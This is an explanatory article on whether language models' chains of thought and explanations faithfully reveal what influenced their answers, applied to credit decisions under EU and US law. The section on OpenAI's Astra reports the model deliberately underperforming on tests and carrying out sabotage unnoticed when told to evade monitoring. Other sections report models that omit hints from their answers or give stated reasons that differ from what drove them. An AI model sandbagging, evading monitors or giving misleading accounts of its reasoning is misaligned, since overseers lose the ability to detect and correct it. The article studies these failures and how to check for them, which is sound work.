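Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a written hint moved the answer, and overall the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate depended heavily on the hint and on what counted as acknowledging it:

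| Hint | Answers that moved | Reasoning depends on the hint, according to a judge model | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
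| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent the rest to three other models. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached C by its own reasoning, which probably explains much of the gap between 53.9% and 97.3%. No people labelled the cases, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate.

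The 35.5% may also be too low, because some answers move to the hinted option by chance. These count as failures to mention the hint, even though the model didn't use it. Suppose 6% of a model's answers would change if someone asked again, and about a third of those, or 2% of all answers, would land on the hinted option. Young ran each hint 5,976 times, so about 120 moves would be accidental. That would be about 4% of 3,232 cases, but nearly a fifth of 650.

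Even so, the two hints that the judge found models acknowledged least often resemble everyday office influences: a senior person's opinion and the model's previous answer. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%, and a treasurer's passing remark is more like a helpful hint.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more direct hints, a more lenient judge and possible changes to the model. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

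### What the answer leaves out

Many users see only the final answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hints:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

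Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. The figures do not fully support this, because the instructions asked for exactly one option, which left little room to mention the hint. Whatever the reason for the omission, a reader would usually learn about the hint from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning but never from its answers alone.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

Models' written reasoning may be becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how much incriminating information about the model's own misbehaviour its chain of thought contains, according to the technical report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The overview gives no figure for the fall, but the technical report calls it "substantial", as quoted in The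 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests with that instruction, but monitorability also fell in ordinary tests without it.

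OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. If the monitor that raised the flags relies on the chain of thought, some of that difference could arise because Astra's written reasoning reveals less. The share of summaries left unedited at NatWest has a similar problem, since it depends on how much the advisers notice.

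These results make Astra's chain of thought weaker evidence of what influenced an answer, because the model has more control over what appears there. They don't measure how well Astra explains a ranking of loan offers.

### Work that has to be written down

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help a monitor without mirroring the model's computation, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour that matters. OpenAI tested this in 13 evaluations, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency. Reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than watching only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

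The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Suppose the treasurer asks whether the company will stay within its debt limit in each of the next eight quarters, with debt, earnings and the limit all changing. The model has to work out eight ratios, and it will probably write them down because later steps use them. If the ratio for the fifth quarter is wrong, she can find the line where the error occurs. A model doesn't need to do such work to adopt a professor's suggestion that the answer is C, so the hint experiments test models on tasks where they have least need to write anything.

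Another way to test this is to interfere with the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, also cited by Young, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably between tasks. If the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, the model probably didn't rely much on that step.

OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may lie mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers of calculation several times before writing the next word. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so more tasks could need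 little written reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further.

### Facts, choices and rankings

For many business uses, the treasurer doesn't need to know how the model worked. If a summary gives the debt limit as 3.0 times earnings, the treasurer can confirm the figure in the amendment, whether the model read the clause carefully or guessed.

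Selecting, weighting and ranking are harder to check. No passage in the loan agreement shows that a one-page summary should mention the dividend bar, and none of the five offers shows on its own that it is better than the others. For these judgments, the model's stated reasons may be all she has, but she can still test them.

She can start by checking the facts in the model's stated reasons. If the model puts Northgate's offer first for having the fewest restrictions on dividends, but Northgate's has two and another bank's has only one, the reason is false, and it doesn't matter how the model reached it. If the reason is true, she can apply it to every offer. If the model ranked the other offers by interest rate, the stated reason doesn't explain the whole ranking.

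She can also reverse the hint experiment by removing the detail she suspects of influencing the answer and asking again. Because answers vary between runs, she needs to run each version several times. Suppose Northgate comes first in nine of ten runs with the remark about the finance director and in three of ten without it. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance only about one time in 50, so the remark probably matters, even if the model's stated reason is dividends. The test can detect only the influences she thinks to check.

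A better arrangement is to produce the answer from the stated reasons. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into program code, and running the code gives the answer. This isn't possible for open-ended questions, but it suits the loan offers. The model can copy each bank's interest rate, fees and restrictions into a table, and the treasurer can check every figure against the offers. She can then decide how much each factor should count, and a spreadsheet can rank the offers using her weights.

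### More accurate or more trusting

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or discourage her from looking for one. To tell which, a company has to count right and wrong recommendations separately. In this invented example, a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that helps her check |
|---|---|---|---|
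| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 81 | 91 |

The persuasive explanation slightly improves overall accuracy, but the reviewer now accepts 50% more wrong recommendations. A company that measured only overall accuracy, or asked its staff whether they found the explanations helpful, would miss this increase.

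The debate experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues shows that explanations can make people more accurate. In that experiment, though, a program had verified the quotations, and each argument was paired with an opposing one. There is no opposing argument when one model explains its own answer.

The adjudicators who re-read disputed news summaries for Atasoy and colleagues saw one-sided explanations of this kind. No other group judged the same summaries without the explanations, so we can't tell from the result whether the explanations helped or misled the adjudicators.

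A company can run that comparison itself by putting known errors into some recommendations, hiding the explanations from half of its reviewers and counting how many errors each half catches. If the reviewers with explanations catch fewer, the explanations are making review worse, even if they sound sensible. The debate result also suggests asking for the strongest case against a recommendation, with quotations the reviewer can look up.

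### A refusal over ten euros a month

The law requires reasons for some decisions, and refusing someone credit is one of the clearest cases. A dispute in Austria shows what can go wrong when the reasons don't match the result.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automatic credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough. The company gave no further explanation, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the court's decision.

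CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to give her. A court-appointed expert had proposed that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information.

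*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-203/22, 27 February 2025) requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person it assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. The company must do this even if its system is complicated. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. They also held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

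A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request is incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the court in Vienna, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

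The case involved a scoring system, and the judges didn't discuss language models. But "actually applied" is a difficult standard for a lender that uses a language model to meet. Suppose a bank refuses any loan whose monthly repayments would exceed 35% of the applicant's income. It refuses an applicant who earns €2,400 a month and would repay €1,050, or about 44%. The bank can tell her that she would have passed with an income of €3,000 (1,050 / 0.35), and she can check the arithmetic.

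Suppose a language model reads her application, recommends refusal and gives the same reason. The bank changes her income to €3,000, and the model still recommends refusal. The recommendation changes only when the bank deletes a four-month gap in her employment. Her repayments may be a good reason to refuse her, but they don't explain the model's recommendation. If the bank refuses her automatically and sends her that reason, it hasn't described the procedure it applied.

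### American refusal letters

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice*. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the notice to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds in its official interpretation that lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons.

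In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 documents, including its guidance on how this regulation applies to AI, but the regulation still stands. One withdrawn circular, listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Another, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), covered lenders that use AI and tick a reason on a sample form even when it doesn't accurately identify why they refused credit. The bureau didn't dispute any of the documents' conclusions in its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

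The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to refusal notices. The most prominent removes the test that let people challenge a lending policy for its unequal effects. So a lender in late 2026 still has to give its specific, principal reasons, but has less official help in identifying them when a model was involved. Ticking a box for an inaccurate reason would be hard to reconcile with the regulation's wording.

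American law requires the lender to give the reasons for its own action. If a loan officer reads the application herself and refuses it because of the repayments, the repayments are the reason, whatever the model relied on. If she just approves the model's recommendation, the notice is only as accurate as the model's explanation of that recommendation.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses an AI system, not the one that built it, must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one isn't limited to fully automated decisions. It covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk,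 according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that as the date on which the Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed other provisions but did not change Article 86.

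However, the amendment delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that refuses a loan in late 2026 therefore probably owes no explanation under Article 86 yet, and one that keeps an older system unchanged may not owe one in 2028 either, though a court could read the text differently. The GDPR duty already covers fully automated refusals, so a bank gains little by waiting for Article 86 to apply.

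### A record that someone can test

None of these rules supplies a list of what to keep for a decision that involved a language model. A bank that wants to answer an applicant, a regulator or a court could keep the following:

| Record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The data and documents exactly as the model received them | Whether a figure was wrong or a page missing |
| The model's name and version, the instructions and the date | Which system the bank used, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
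| The passage behind each factual claim | Whether the source supports it |
| The model's output, with its chain of thought labelled as the model's own account | Whether the stated reasons agree with the other records |
| Results of reruns with changed data | Which facts altered the recommendation |
| Who decided, what they read and why | Whether a person made the decision |

The bank should do the reruns when it makes the decision. Suppliers withdraw old versions, so if an applicant complains a year later, the model may no longer be available. The documents contain private information, so the bank needs to set a date for deleting them that leaves time for complaints.

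For the applicant who would be repaying 44% of her income, the entry might read: "4 November. Refused. Repayments would be €1,050 on an income of €2,400 (payslip, page 1; bank statement, page 3). Our limit is 35%. The model also recommended refusal, but reruns show that its recommendation depended on a gap in employment, which our policy ignores. I read both documents and applied the limit myself." The officer signs the entry. The letter to the applicant can then give the repayments as the reason, because that is why the officer refused the loan. The entry also gives the team that runs the model a fault to investigate.
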